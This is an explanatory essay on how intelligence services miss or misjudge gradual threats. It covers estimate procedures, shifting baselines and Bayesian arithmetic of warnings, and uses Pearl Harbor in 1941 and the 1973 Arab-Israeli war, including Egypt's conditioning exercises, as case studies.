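# Strategic surprise from gradual change in intelligence analysis

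## Strategic surprise, warning and the problem of slow change

Strategic surprise is a development that overturns a government's planning assumptions and forces a major response it had not prepared. Intelligence services try to prevent it by warning decision makers, early enough for them to act, when they judge that a threat is forming. Most writing on the subject deals with attacks, such as Pearl Harbor in 1941 or the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Other threats build up gradually, with no single date. A rival adds ships or missiles, or improves a technology, in steps too small for any one report to cause alarm, and after some years the balance has changed. Analysts may miss such a change, or see it and revise their estimates too little. They may also make the opposite mistake and report growth that has not happened.

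### Estimates and the people who write them

An intelligence estimate is a judgment about something that analysts cannot observe directly or that has not happened yet, such as the number of missiles a rival will have in five years. In the United States the most formal kind is the National Intelligence Estimate. The Congressional Research Service described the process in *Intelligence Estimates* (2011). The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the work. Terms of reference set out the main issues and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies negotiate over it. The agency heads and the director then consider it. An agency that disagrees can record its view in the text or a footnote, but the conclusions count as the director's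 official position. The finished estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers and the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress.

The procedure brings disagreements into the open, but it also favours continuity. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2004 internal review which found that the drafters are usually the analysts whose earlier work the estimate draws on, and that most of the job is compiling old judgments and debating points of dispute. Many estimates are also serial, which means that the agencies estimate the same quantity at intervals, usually by revising the last edition. Analysts then start from the old figure, which creates a standing risk of anchoring, or keeping a new estimate too close to the starting figure.

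The office that runs this process has had three heads in 2026. Tulsi Gabbard left in June, and the acting director, Bill Pulte, cut staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director*). Jay Clayton took over in August and wants to return the office to traditional work such as coordinating the 18 intelligence agencies, according to Palmer (2026, *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*). In October he also took on the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). A national estimate of Chinese AI would now express the position of an official who also makes American AI policy.

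Estimators usually treat a threat as a combination of capability and hostile intention, and they try to judge both. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a study for the US National Intelligence University, collects earlier writers' conclusions about each. Intentions are hard to judge partly because, as a government task force observed in 1992, foreign leaders often have not made up their minds early in a crisis. Cynthia Grabo, whose handbook on warning is a standard work, held that warning had failed more often through poor political perception than through lack of military evidence. She added that nearly every Western nation had at some time badly misjudged a rival's capabilities too. The scholar Michael Handel thought it always safer to plan against capabilities, but a government that does so will prepare for many things the rival never does. Where change is slow, though, capability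 is usually easier to track than intention, because shipyards and missile silos take years to build and leave traces, while a leader can change course quickly.

National estimates also describe foreign forces without comparing them with American ones. The Congressional Research Service gives an example in which this omission accompanied an overestimate. In late 1990 intelligence assessments forecast that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties, and several senators voted against authorising it largely for that reason. The ground war ended in days. A former staff member complained that the Senate's intelligence committee had never received an assessment comparing American and Iraqi forces, and had never heard that stealth aircraft would take part.

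### What makes a surprise strategic

In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) drew four criteria from a review of historical cases.

- The perpetrator: who holds the new capability matters. A rival's acquisition of it can be strategic even if the United States had it first.
- The surprised party: this must be a decision maker responsible for policy in the area.
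- The level of disruption: the development must upset the existing equilibrium deeply and widely in at least one domain.
- The context and response: the development must warrant a major response or shift of policy. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, for example, the United States founded a new defence research agency.

On the second criterion, an event can be a strategic surprise to a minister without surprising a specialist. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that a decision maker who has heard a warning may still be surprised, because the warning came too early, the event seemed improbable, other business was more pressing, or the message did not suit the agenda. Their modern example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Most AI researchers took it calmly, but it shocked policymakers in Washington, who had assumed that China could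 not compete with frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of their time, while it was short of compute, the computing power used to train and run such systems.

The fourth criterion is the weakest. Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that it makes the label partly discretionary, since policymakers choose whether to respond. This is a bigger problem with slow change, because a government that never adds up the small changes never responds to their total, and by this test nothing strategic has happened until somebody reacts. The criterion helps historians classify past surprises but is of little use to analysts trying to anticipate them.

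### How steady growth hides a doubling

Take an invented rival with 100 missiles, whose force grows by 8 percent a year.

| Year | Missiles | Growth on the previous year | Growth since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 108 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 117 | 8% | 17% |
| 3 | 126 | 8% | 26% |
| 6 | 159 | 8% | 59% |
| 9 | 200 | 8% | 100% |

At 8 percent growth a year, the rival's missile force doubles in about nine years, but no annual report shows a striking jump. If the rival had bought 100 missiles overnight, the next report would have listed 200 instead of 100, and every reader would have noticed.

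An analyst's reading of such a series depends on the baseline, the earlier state with which a new observation is compared. Suppose an office issues a warning when growth reaches 20 percent. It will never issue one if it compares each count with the year before, but it will in year 3 if it compares each count with year 0. A baseline that moves along with the change, and so hides the total, is called a shifting baseline. The AI effect is similar in that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, so the standard rises as machines improve. Measurement error adds to the difficulty. If the counts may be wrong by 10 percent either way, one year's growth is within the margin of error, though the doubling is not.

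An analyst who notices every increase can still fall behind through conservative updating, which means changing a belief in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants. If the analyst closes only a fifth of the gap between the last estimate and the new count each year, the estimate in year 9 will be 157 missiles, after nine upward revisions, when the actual force is 200. The same series can also lead to an overestimate. If an analyst projects 8 percent growth for another nine years, the forecast will be 400 missiles, which is wrong by a factor of two if the rival stops building in year 10.

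Researchers on public crises have studied how much attention slow change receives. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define a creeping crisis as a threat to shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, shows itself in precursor events, attracts varying attention, and meets only a partial or insufficient response. They treat the growth of the threat and the attention it receives as separate variables. For example, Dutch experts warned about organised crime for years, but politicians made it a priority only after the murder of the lawyer Derk Wiersum in September 2019. Handling a symptom well can even make matters worse, because attention fades while the underlying threat keeps growing. Ekengren and Martynenko have since recommended the framework to governments as a way to agree on indicators and thresholds for early action. However,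 the definition excludes slow threats that officials handled well in time, which makes it less useful for learning what works.

### Unseen, misread or ignored

Sometimes nobody observes the change. Analysts rely on indicators, which are observable facts chosen in advance because they should change if a threat is growing. Proctor found broad agreement that a good indicator is timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique to the threat. A rival can evade these indicators by concealing its activity or by taking a route that none of them covers. In *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, Davis (2002) recounts a 1998 missile-threat commission's argument that a hostile state might buy or steal the technology and field missiles without elaborate testing, which would leave analysts with no such tests to detect.

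In other cases analysts have the facts and misread them. For a year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, CIA analysts repeatedly judged that it was unlikely to start a war soon, because they assumed it needed several years to recover from its war with Iran. According to Davis, so many analysts shared this assumption that they rarely examined it. Such errors often come from mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival reasons, values and builds as one would oneself. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 after an open campaign pledge to resume testing, and an inquiry into the tests warned analysts against mirror imaging. Misreading is also easy because signals, the information that points to the real threat, arrive among noise, information that is irrelevant or points to something else. Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor made the distinction between signals and noise standard.

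In other cases, analysts understand the change but nobody acts. Henry Kissinger reportedly told intelligence officers that they had warned him but had not convinced him. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that the major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders and much less from analysts' failing to detect the relevant data. Leaders have reasons for caution, because money and attention spent on one threat are unavailable for another, and any warning may turn out to be a false alarm. Davis describes the analyst's dilemma: proof that the enemy is at the gate comes too late, and a prediction without hard evidence persuades no one. Writers disagree about whether a false alarm or a missed attack does more harm. Some hold that leaders forgive a false alarm more readily, others that repeated false alarms dull their response. A slow build-up makes the choice harder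 because the evidence seldom changes enough in any one week to give an analyst an obvious occasion to speak.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) rejects calling each case a success or a failure, because a single warning can go well at one stage and badly at another. Ikani instead grades warnings on three dimensions. The analytical dimension covers seeing and understanding the threat, the process dimension covers getting the message to the right people, and the political dimension covers their willingness to take it seriously. Each dimension has five grades: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure and complete failure.

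| Case, as Ikani grades it | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and COVID-19 | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| United States and Russian interference in the 2016 election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| European Union and Crimea, 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

Calling all three cases "failures" would obscure what went wrong in each. British planners expected a pandemic but prepared for influenza. A 2018 risk assessment scored the impact of influenza at five out of five, and that of newly identified infections at only three. In the American case, the intelligence agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic National Committee's network. The FBI agent who telephoned the committee reached a general help desk, and a staff member doubted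 that the caller was from the FBI. Full cooperation began only in June 2016. The European Union had warnings from its own diplomats and from the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers, whom colleagues discounted as hawks on Russia. Better intelligence collection would have done little to help the Americans or the Europeans.

Ikani assigned the grades by judgment from 23 public records, and another reader might raise or lower some of them. The scheme also assumes that warning loses its value after a certain point, which is easier to identify for an invasion than for a twenty-year build-up.

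### Learning from past failures

Anyone who studies these cases knows how they ended, and that knowledge makes the signals look clearer than they were. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA, 1999), Richards Heuer argued that hindsight leads analysts to overrate their own past performance and outsiders to underrate the value of analysts' work. He thought these biases were difficult and perhaps impossible to overcome, because they come from the way the mind works and not merely from self-interest. A fair test of an old estimate is therefore whether the evidence available at the time, including the noise, supported it.

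The choice of cases also misleads. Proctor and Ikani both find that research on warning consists largely of close studies of single failures, and Davis notes that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a tally of successful warnings. Successes often stay secret, and they can look like false alarms because a government that heeds a warning may prevent the event. An inquiry into ten failures might find an ignored dissenter in every one, but researchers could not infer the cause from this without also examining ten successes, where there may have been just as many dissenters, most of them wrong.

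The attacks of 1941 and 1973 test whether analysts can pick out signals amid noise and routine. The laboratory experiments test whether people notice gradual change and revise their beliefs far enough. The records of Britain's decline and of Soviet, Iraqi and Chinese weapons programmes test whether estimates were too low, too high or wrong about the path of change. The AI cases test whether the same errors recur when analysts have no agreed unit for measuring a rival's progress.

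## Pearl Harbor, 1941: warning signals and background noise

On the morning of 7 December 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers attacked the United States Pacific Fleet at its base in Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. Although the attack was sudden, studying it produced the field's best-known explanation of how a well-informed government can fail to see a threat. The records are unusually full. A joint committee of the U.S. Congress heard 43 witnesses and took some 15,000 pages of testimony.

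### What officials had in hand

The best American information came from codebreaking. The codebreaking historian David Kahn described its state on the eve of the attack in a 1991 article that HistoryNet republished. The codebreakers could usually read messages enciphered on PURPLE, the machine that Japan's embassies used, within hours. Messages in the more complex code that Japan's consulates used took about a week on average, and 10 to 15 percent of them were never solved. Officials called the diplomatic material MAGIC. In the main naval code, the codebreakers understood only 10 to 15 percent of each message. Washington therefore knew a great deal about what Tokyo told its diplomats but very little about what it told its fleet. Naval radio units in Hawaii and the Philippines also tracked Japanese ships by their call signs and by direction finding, without reading their messages.

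Those in authority already believed that war was close. On 24 November the Navy Department told Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, that a surprise Japanese move was possible, and on 27 November it sent him a dispatch to be considered a war warning, according to Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. Officers in Hawaii had even described such an attack months earlier. Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a digest of the congressional report, cites a February 1941 letter in which Kimmel called a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor a possibility. In March, two air commanders in Hawaii, General Martin and Admiral Bellinger, wrote that a fast raiding force might arrive with no warning from intelligence.

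The open question was where Japan would strike, and most of the clues fitted more than one answer.

| Clue | Reading after the attack | Reading available before it |
|---|---|---|
| Radio units lost track of the Japanese carriers | They were crossing the North Pacific in radio silence | They were in home waters, as they had been when they fell silent in February and July |
| Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate to report ships by area of the harbour, and later to report twice a week | Japan was preparing to bomb the ships | Japanese intelligence was thorough, or wanted shorter messages |
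| On 1 December the Japanese navy changed its call signs after one month instead of the usual six | It was hiding the carriers' voyage | It was preparing the expected advance to the south |
| Japanese diplomatic posts destroyed their codes | War was days away | War was near, but it might begin anywhere |
| A caller in Japan asked a member of the Mori family in Honolulu about aircraft, searchlights, ships and flowers | Someone was checking the defences | It was nothing to become excited about, in the view of the Army command in Hawaii |

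Kahn counted the intercepted messages about ship movements between 1 August and 6 December 1941. Fifty-nine dealt with the Philippines, 20 with Hawaii, and others with Panama, San Francisco, San Diego and Seattle. An analyst who ranked targets by the number of messages would have put the Philippines well ahead of Hawaii. That ranking would have been reasonable, since Japan attacked the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor. Much of the noise was accurate information about other Japanese operations.

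### How the offices divided the material

Intelligence officers carried MAGIC in locked briefcases to a handful of senior people, waited while they read it, then took it back and burned it. The secrecy protected the source, because Japan would have changed its codes if it had learned they were broken. It also kept the material from people whose work depended on it. According to the Central Intelligence Group's digest, in February 1941 Tokyo sent its Washington embassy an outline of the espionage information it wanted, and nobody told the FBI, which was responsible for catching spies. The general in charge of the Army's intelligence branch had no access to MAGIC, although one of his subordinates delivered it to others.

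Each service also assumed that the other had passed on intelligence. The Army did not forward the intercepts to its commander in Hawaii, General Walter Short, because it considered its own codes insecure. The Army's intelligence chief believed that the Navy would inform Short. Admiral Stark, the chief of naval operations, and Admiral Turner, his head of war plans, both wrongly thought that Kimmel was receiving MAGIC, and neither checked in more than six months.

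In Hawaii, Kimmel learned between 3 and 6 December that Japanese posts were destroying their codes, but he did not tell Short because he did not think it vital. Short later testified that no other information would have affected him more. Some evidence suggests that Short heard about it anyway through his own staff, though the committee's minority thought this unproven. Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, while Kimmel assumed that the Army had put its radar, guns and fighters on alert.

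Better distribution of intelligence might have helped, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. Rear Admiral Edwin Layton later argued that a PURPLE machine in Hawaii would have let commanders there predict the attack. Kahn replied that the American forces in the Philippines had one and were surprised too.

### Wohlstetter's argument

Roberta Wohlstetter was a historian at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the American military. The Pentagon at first classified her study of Pearl Harbor, so for a time she could not read it herself (RAND, *Roberta Wohlstetter*, 2019). In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Wohlstetter reconstructed the evidence as it had looked to the participants and rejected both popular explanations, negligence by the commanders and a plot by President Roosevelt.

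Wohlstetter argued that a general shortage of information could not explain the surprise. Besides the intercepts and the radio tracking, Washington had good reporting from its embassy in Tokyo, from British intelligence and from newspaper correspondents. She concluded that the United States had never had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy.

She attributed the surprise to the noise around the signals. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Intractability of Strategic Surprise* (1996) summarises what she counted as noise. Some of it was useless information, and some were signs of an attack elsewhere, such as a Japanese advance into Siberia. Earlier false alarms had dulled the response to later alerts. The Japanese also concealed some signals and planted misleading ones.

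Noise alone would only slow down a diligent reader. Wohlstetter also argued that people notice the signals that support what they already expect. An officer who expected Japan to move south could easily take the missing carriers as further evidence that it would.

A signal may fail as a warning even when someone notices it. News of the attack on Pearl Harbor reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck there, but the strike still caught the American forces unprepared. Their commanders correctly believed that Japan's large carriers were all committed at Hawaii, but wrongly believed that the Japanese Zero fighter lacked the range to reach them from Formosa. Wohlstetter therefore distinguished between having a signal, perceiving it as a warning, and getting action on it.

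Wohlstetter also defended analysts' caution. Most steps towards an attack are reversible, so an analyst may read each one correctly and still predict an attack that the enemy calls off. She thought that governments could reduce this uncertainty but never remove it, and that their plans had to work despite it. In a later paper comparing Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis, she recommended that governments prepare a more selective range of responses so that they could act on ambiguous information.

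The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the foreword to her book, and SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces much of it. Schelling blamed strategic analysis more than warning. The government had been expecting an attack, he wrote, and "just expected wrong". Planners had confused the unfamiliar with the improbable, so they did not seriously consider possibilities that looked strange to them. Yet once Japan had decided on war with the United States, striking the fleet was hardly reckless, because a force stationed in Hawaii as a deterrent was also an excellent target. He thought "a poverty of expectations", a fixation on a few familiar dangers, was a greater danger for the future than a lack of skill in reading signals.

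Martin and Bellinger had anticipated the attack in a written estimate in March 1941, eight months before it happened. When the Japanese carriers disappeared in late November, naval intelligence asked whether their silence fitted the expected advance to the south, but apparently never seriously tested it against the March estimate. Adding possibilities to a list does little good if analysts don't go back to it when new evidence arrives.

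### The arithmetic of a rare event

Wohlstetter used no equations, but a short calculation shows why a good clue can deserve little confidence. Suppose that a rival is preparing an attack in one period out of 200, and that an indicator appears in 80 percent of those periods and in 5 percent of ordinary ones. In 1,000 periods, the rival will be preparing an attack in 5, and the indicator will appear in 4 of them. It will also appear in about 50 of the 995 ordinary periods. Only 4 of the roughly 54 sightings are genuine, so one sighting raises the probability that the rival is preparing an attack from 0.5 percent to about 7 percent.

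Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the same result. The odds before the sighting are 1 to 199. The indicator is 16 times as likely during preparations as in ordinary periods (80 divided by 5), so the odds after the sighting are 16 to 199, or about 7 percent. An analyst who sees only that the indicator is right 80 percent of the time and forgets how rare attacks are will be far too confident.

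A second indicator of the same quality would help a lot if it were independent of the first. The office then has to choose a rule for issuing warnings. The table gives the average results over 1,000 periods, or about 19 years if each period is a week.

| Rule for warning | Preparations caught, out of 5 | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either indicator appears | 4.8 | 97 | 5% |
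| The first indicator appears | 4.0 | 50 | 7% |
| Both indicators appear | 3.2 | 2.5 | 56% |

The loosest rule misses almost nothing but produces about five false alarms a year. The strictest produces about one every eight years but misses more than a third of the preparations. With the same evidence, an office can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Engineers worked out this trade-off in the 1950s in signal detection theory, the study of how to pick out a signal from random noise.

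The right rule for ordering an alert depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a timely alert would prevent the whole loss, it is worth ordering whenever the probability of attack is greater than the harm done by the alert divided by the harm done by being surprised. At 7 percent, an alert is justified if surprise would do more than about 13 times as much harm as the alert. This calculation assumes that every alert does the same harm, but Wohlstetter's evidence on earlier false alarms suggests that each one makes the next alert less effective.

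The table also assumes that the indicators are independent, but the clues of 1941 were not. The destruction of codes, the change of call signs and the diplomatic deadlines all followed from one decision to go to war. Together they showed that war was nearly certain, but they did little to show whether the target would be Hawaii or Manila, because an officer would have expected the same clues in either case.

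### A probabilistic reanalysis

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied Bayes' rule to the last ten days before the attack to find out what a careful analyst might have concluded at the time. They divided the Pacific into areas and calculated, in half-day steps, where the Japanese carriers might be and which of six targets they might be heading for. They based their starting probabilities on their reading of American documents of the period. After diplomatic talks broke down and a report came in that two Japanese task forces were forming, the probability that Oahu was the target rose from 6.2 to 9.5 percent, and that of Manila Bay from 55 to 85 percent.

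From 27 November the only new evidence was the carriers' radio silence. Blum and Paté-Cornell judged silence 80 percent likely if the carriers were in home waters or on the open ocean out of reach of any target, 50 percent likely if they were close to a target, and 20 percent likely if they were near China or the Japanese-held islands, where American analysts expected much radio traffic. The carriers could have reached Manila early, but Oahu was farther away, so each further half-day of silence made Manila somewhat less likely as a target and Oahu somewhat more likely. The Office of Naval Intelligence instead took the silence to mean that the carriers were in port.

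The estimates shifted slowly, and by 6 December the calculated probability of an attack on Oahu within the next week was still only 2.5 percent. The probability for Manila had started so much higher that it still exceeded Oahu's after ten days of silence.

Even so, the model recommends an alert for Oahu on 2 December because it treats an alert as far less harmful than an unwarned strike. Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from an unwarned strike on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert at 0.00001. By the rule given above, a probability of one in 100,000 would be enough to justify an alert. They acknowledge that these values rest on their own sense of history and that there is only the slightest evidence that American leaders thought in such terms. The model also assumes that an attack will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. It assigns the same loss to every alert,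 with no allowance for a garrison that stops taking them seriously. The model's recommendation is therefore poor evidence that officers should have sounded the alarm that day.

The 2.5 percent is more informative, although it too depends on judgments made seventy years later. If it is right, an analyst who used the silence properly would still have thought an attack on Oahu unlikely, which supports Schelling's description of the failure as an ordinary blunder. Kimmel accepted an estimate that the carriers were probably in home waters. It might have been better to tell him that there was one chance in 40 of an attack on his fleet within the week. Manila would still have been the likelier target, but he would have had a reason to move some of his patrols. The approaching Japanese had worked out from radio bearings that American patrol planes were flying only southwest of Oahu, and they came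 from the north.

This kind of calculation cannot show that its own starting probabilities are wrong. Blum and Paté-Cornell add that it can produce alerts only for crises somebody has already imagined, so Schelling's problem remains. They consider the method better for warning of an imminent attack than for long-range warning.

### Were the signals there at all?

Several critics have rejected the premise that the right information was available and merely hard to find. Ariel Levite, in a 1987 book on strategic surprise, held that specific signals of the attack were missing rather than buried. Kahn wrote, "There were no true signals." Japan told neither its ambassadors nor its consuls about the plan, and it never radioed the carriers a message mentioning Pearl Harbor. Better sorting of the available intelligence therefore could not have uncovered a statement of the plan. Kahn thought that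 better coverage, such as radio interception from the Tokyo embassy or a spy high in the Japanese government, might have given the United States a chance, but that it would not have been easy to arrange.

The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "signal". Wohlstetter counted any clue that pointed towards the action, while Kahn wanted a clear indication, so the request for a map of the harbour was a signal only by her definition. The congressional committee took a middle position. It did not think that officers could have recognised a plan to bomb the harbour, but it found that the messages showed a particular interest in the fleet's base and that Washington should have sent them to Hawaii. After the war, however, Japanese officials did not list the consulate's harbour plan among the information that the attacking force had used, so the clue that looks most damning in hindsight may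 have had little to do with the attack.

Wohlstetter has the better case about the approach of war, but the critics have the better case about the location of the attack. The clues that separated Hawaii from other targets were few and weak, which is also why Blum and Paté-Cornell's figure rose so slowly. The committee judged that with "greater imagination" someone should have concluded that Pearl Harbor was a likely target, but that was a lot to expect from such clues.

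Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, turned the criticism into a general theory by comparing failures with successes. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl (2013) argues that prevention depends more on precise, tactical intelligence and leaders willing to listen to it than on better analysis or more imagination. His main comparison is with the Battle of Midway in June 1942. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* recounts that, after Pearl Harbor, the Navy's codebreakers in Hawaii worked for months on the Japanese naval code until they could read enough to conclude that Japan was planning a major attack on Midway Island. To confirm that the Japanese designator "AF" meant Midway, they had the garrison there broadcast a false report that it was short of water, and soon afterwards they intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water.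 The intercept left little doubt about the target, unlike the ordinary clues of 1941, which had each fitted several.

Midway also differed from Pearl Harbor in other ways. The country was already at war, and the attack on Hawaii had taught commanders to take such warnings seriously. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) stresses that intelligence officers knew exactly whom to warn and that the recipient knew it was his job to respond. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) gives much of the credit to one man, who convinced Admiral Chester Nimitz, then commander of the Pacific Fleet, that he could trust the analysis. Two battles cannot show how much of the difference came from precision and how much from trust. Dahl tested the theory on nine more cases, but a review of the book for Air University Press called his analysis of them cursory and limited to the American point of view.

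Wohlstetter's defenders can also accept Dahl's finding without giving up their own position. Precise intelligence is worth having, but a government cannot count on getting it, and Wohlstetter asked how a government should act without it. Richard Betts and other later scholars of strategic surprise agreed with her that the problem has no complete solution.

### From a single attack to slow change

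In Wohlstetter's account, analysts had to pick a few relevant reports out of many irrelevant or misleading ones. When change is gradual, every report of another shipyard or another missile may be correct and relevant without any one of them being decisive. Better filtering does not help an analyst who has accepted all the reports but never added them up.

An indicator might appear in 60 percent of the periods when a rival is building up its forces and in 50 percent of the periods when it is not. If the starting probability of a buildup is again one in 200, a single sighting raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 percent, and an analyst could reasonably decide not to report it. After 29 independent sightings of that strength, the probability is about 50 percent. An office that judges each report separately and then files it will stay at 0.6 percent. Cumulative statistical tests are a formal way to keep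 a running total of the evidence.

The radio silence of 1941 was a small example of this kind of evidence, since it was the same weak observation repeated every half-day. The fleet arrived after ten days, before enough of these observations had accumulated. A military build-up can supply weak evidence for years, but the reports are seldom independent. If 29 reports rest on the same satellite photographs or the same old estimate, together they may provide little more evidence than one.

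Dahl's remedy is also harder to apply to gradual change. Before Midway, Japan had chosen a target and a date, and a message could reveal both. A rival that is expanding its forces year by year may not have decided what to do with them, in which case there is no order for codebreakers to intercept.

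## The 1973 Arab-Israeli war: exercises that became routine

In the early afternoon of 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together. On the Golan Heights 1,400 Syrian tanks advanced on 177 Israeli ones, and along the Suez Canal five Egyptian infantry divisions faced about 450 Israeli soldiers in 16 small forts, according to Brookings' *Enigma*. Israel recovered within three weeks, but more than 2,600 Israelis died. Israeli and American intelligence services had both had ample information before the attack. Penney (2012), in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, describes an American review from that December which found the evidence inconclusive but "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate". Officials had explained away good reports, as in 1941, but this time the attacker had also spent years changing what military activity seemed normal for autumn.

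### The concept

About four in five Israeli soldiers were reservists, who needed roughly two days to mobilise and reach the front, so Israel's war plans depended on warning. Military Intelligence, an army directorate, was responsible for providing it. In 1972 the directorate gave a written assurance that five or six days' notice was much more likely than two. The Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, ran spies but produced no analysis of its own.

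The directorate judged the risk of war by two working assumptions, which Israelis later called "the concept". The first was that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range bombers to hit Israeli airfields and Scud missiles to threaten Tel Aviv, because without them Israel's air force would win as easily as it had in 1967. The second was that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israeli officers thought Egypt was still a couple of years from having these weapons.

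The concept had a sound basis. Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser and a Mossad spy since about 1970, reported that Egypt's leaders reasoned in this way, and many of them did. Gawrych (1996), in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, recounts a meeting in January 1972 at which the war minister, General Sadiq, told President Anwar Sadat that only a major war made sense and that the air force was not ready for one. Sadat wanted a limited war that would restart diplomacy, and in October 1972 he dismissed Sadiq. The concept became out of date when Egyptian planners then designed an attack that did not need control of the air. The army would cross the canal and stop 12 to 15 kilometres beyond it, within range of its own antiaircraft missiles.

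Evidence of the change reached Israel piecemeal. After April 1973 Marwan told the Mossad that Sadat now thought the missile defences were sufficient for a crossing. The Soviet Union delivered Scuds to Egypt in August (according to Brookings) or mid-September (according to Gawrych), which partly met one of the directorate's own conditions. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the Syrian army was in position to attack and that Egypt would probably cooperate. The directorate's leaders dismissed this as vague and probably guesswork. They found a reason to discount each report, but apparently never asked whether the reports together indicated a different Egyptian plan.

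Henry Kissinger later said that Western analysts could not understand why anyone would start an unwinnable war to restore self-respect. Rezk argues instead, in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, that the British and Americans understood Sadat's intentions very well but misjudged the Egyptian army's abilities. Israeli officers made a similar mistake. They knew Egypt's weapons in detail but apparently missed the importance of the water cannon that Egyptian engineers used in training. These allowed Egyptian troops to cut a passage through the sand bank on the Israeli side in about two hours, much faster than the Israelis expected.

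### The alert in May

In April 1973 Marwan warned that war would begin in mid-May. The directorate called the probability very low. The government still mobilised some reservists at the request of David Elazar, the chief of the General Staff. This cost the treasury a great deal, and no attack came.

When the Egyptian exercise ended that month, many of the artillery units stayed near the canal, along with the bridging equipment and the antiaircraft missiles. The next build-up therefore started from a higher level. The episode also raised the directorate's standing. On 3 October its head of research, Aryeh Shalev, told Meir and a few ministers that Egypt was holding an exercise. He reminded Meir that the directorate had been right in May, and she thanked him for calming her down.

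| | Spring 1973 | Autumn 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Marwan's warning | In April: war in mid-May | On 5 October: war the next day |
| Syrian tanks deployed forward | 250 | 850 |
| Syrian antiaircraft missile batteries deployed forward | 2 | 31 |
| The directorate's estimate of war | Very low probability | Low or very low probability |
| Israeli reserves | Partial call-up | No call-up until the morning of 6 October |

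Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to warnings because earlier ones have proved false. Gawrych cites the May alert as an important reason why no senior officer seriously questioned the directorate in the autumn. Nobody can test whether officers would have done so without the May alert, but Shalev evidently thought the earlier episode would persuade his listeners.

### Raising the level of normal activity

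Egypt's autumn manoeuvres had the same effect over a longer period. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) dates the yearly Tahrir exercises, which simulated an invasion across the canal, to the late 1960s and writes that they were meant to accustom Israeli intelligence to a surge of troops each year. The surges did cause alarm at first. The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming* reports that Egypt held such exercises almost every year, and that each time some Israelis feared they concealed a plan to attack.

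In 1973 Egypt's routine exercises concealed its preparations for war. Cairo Radio announced a call-up of reservists on 27 September, and the Egyptian press reported that the manoeuvres would run from 1 to 7 October. Units moved up to the canal to train and then withdrew, leaving some of their men hidden behind the sand rampart. On 4 October the government announced the release of 20,000 troops.

This was a shifting baseline, and Egypt had produced it partly on purpose. An analyst who compared October 1973 with the previous autumn saw another exercise, somewhat larger than usual. Compared with a quiet month several years earlier, the same deployment would have looked like an army preparing to cross. The US Army's deception manual, *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, calls the technique conditioning and says it works because people often miss small changes in indicators, even when they add up to a large one.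 Its main example is the escape of three German warships from the French port of Brest in February 1942. The Germans had jammed British radar at the same time every day until the operators blamed the weather, so the jamming that covered the escape did not alarm them.

Conditioning can mislead even a careful analyst because it makes a warning indicator more common in ordinary periods. In the Pearl Harbor example, the indicator appeared in only 5 percent of ordinary periods, and one sighting raised the probability of an attack to about 7 percent. If the rival holds exercises until the indicator appears in 40 percent of ordinary periods, the same sighting raises the probability to only 1 percent. An analyst who discounts it is reasoning correctly, because the indicator is now nearly worthless.

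Other indicators were still useful, though. Late on 4 October, Israeli intelligence learned that Soviet aircraft were on their way to evacuate the families of Soviet officials from Egypt and Syria, which an exercise would not explain. The news shook General Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, but in its 43-paragraph appraisal the next day the directorate still concluded that Egypt was holding an exercise and that war was improbable.

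*The Crossing of the Suez Canal, October 6 1973* (Abouseada, 2000), an Egyptian brigadier's account, says that Egyptian planners designed their training and mobilisation so as not to alert Israel. But the army also needed the practice, and Gawrych warns that Egyptian accounts tend to make the deception sound more meticulous than it was, and attributes much of its success to Israeli overconfidence.

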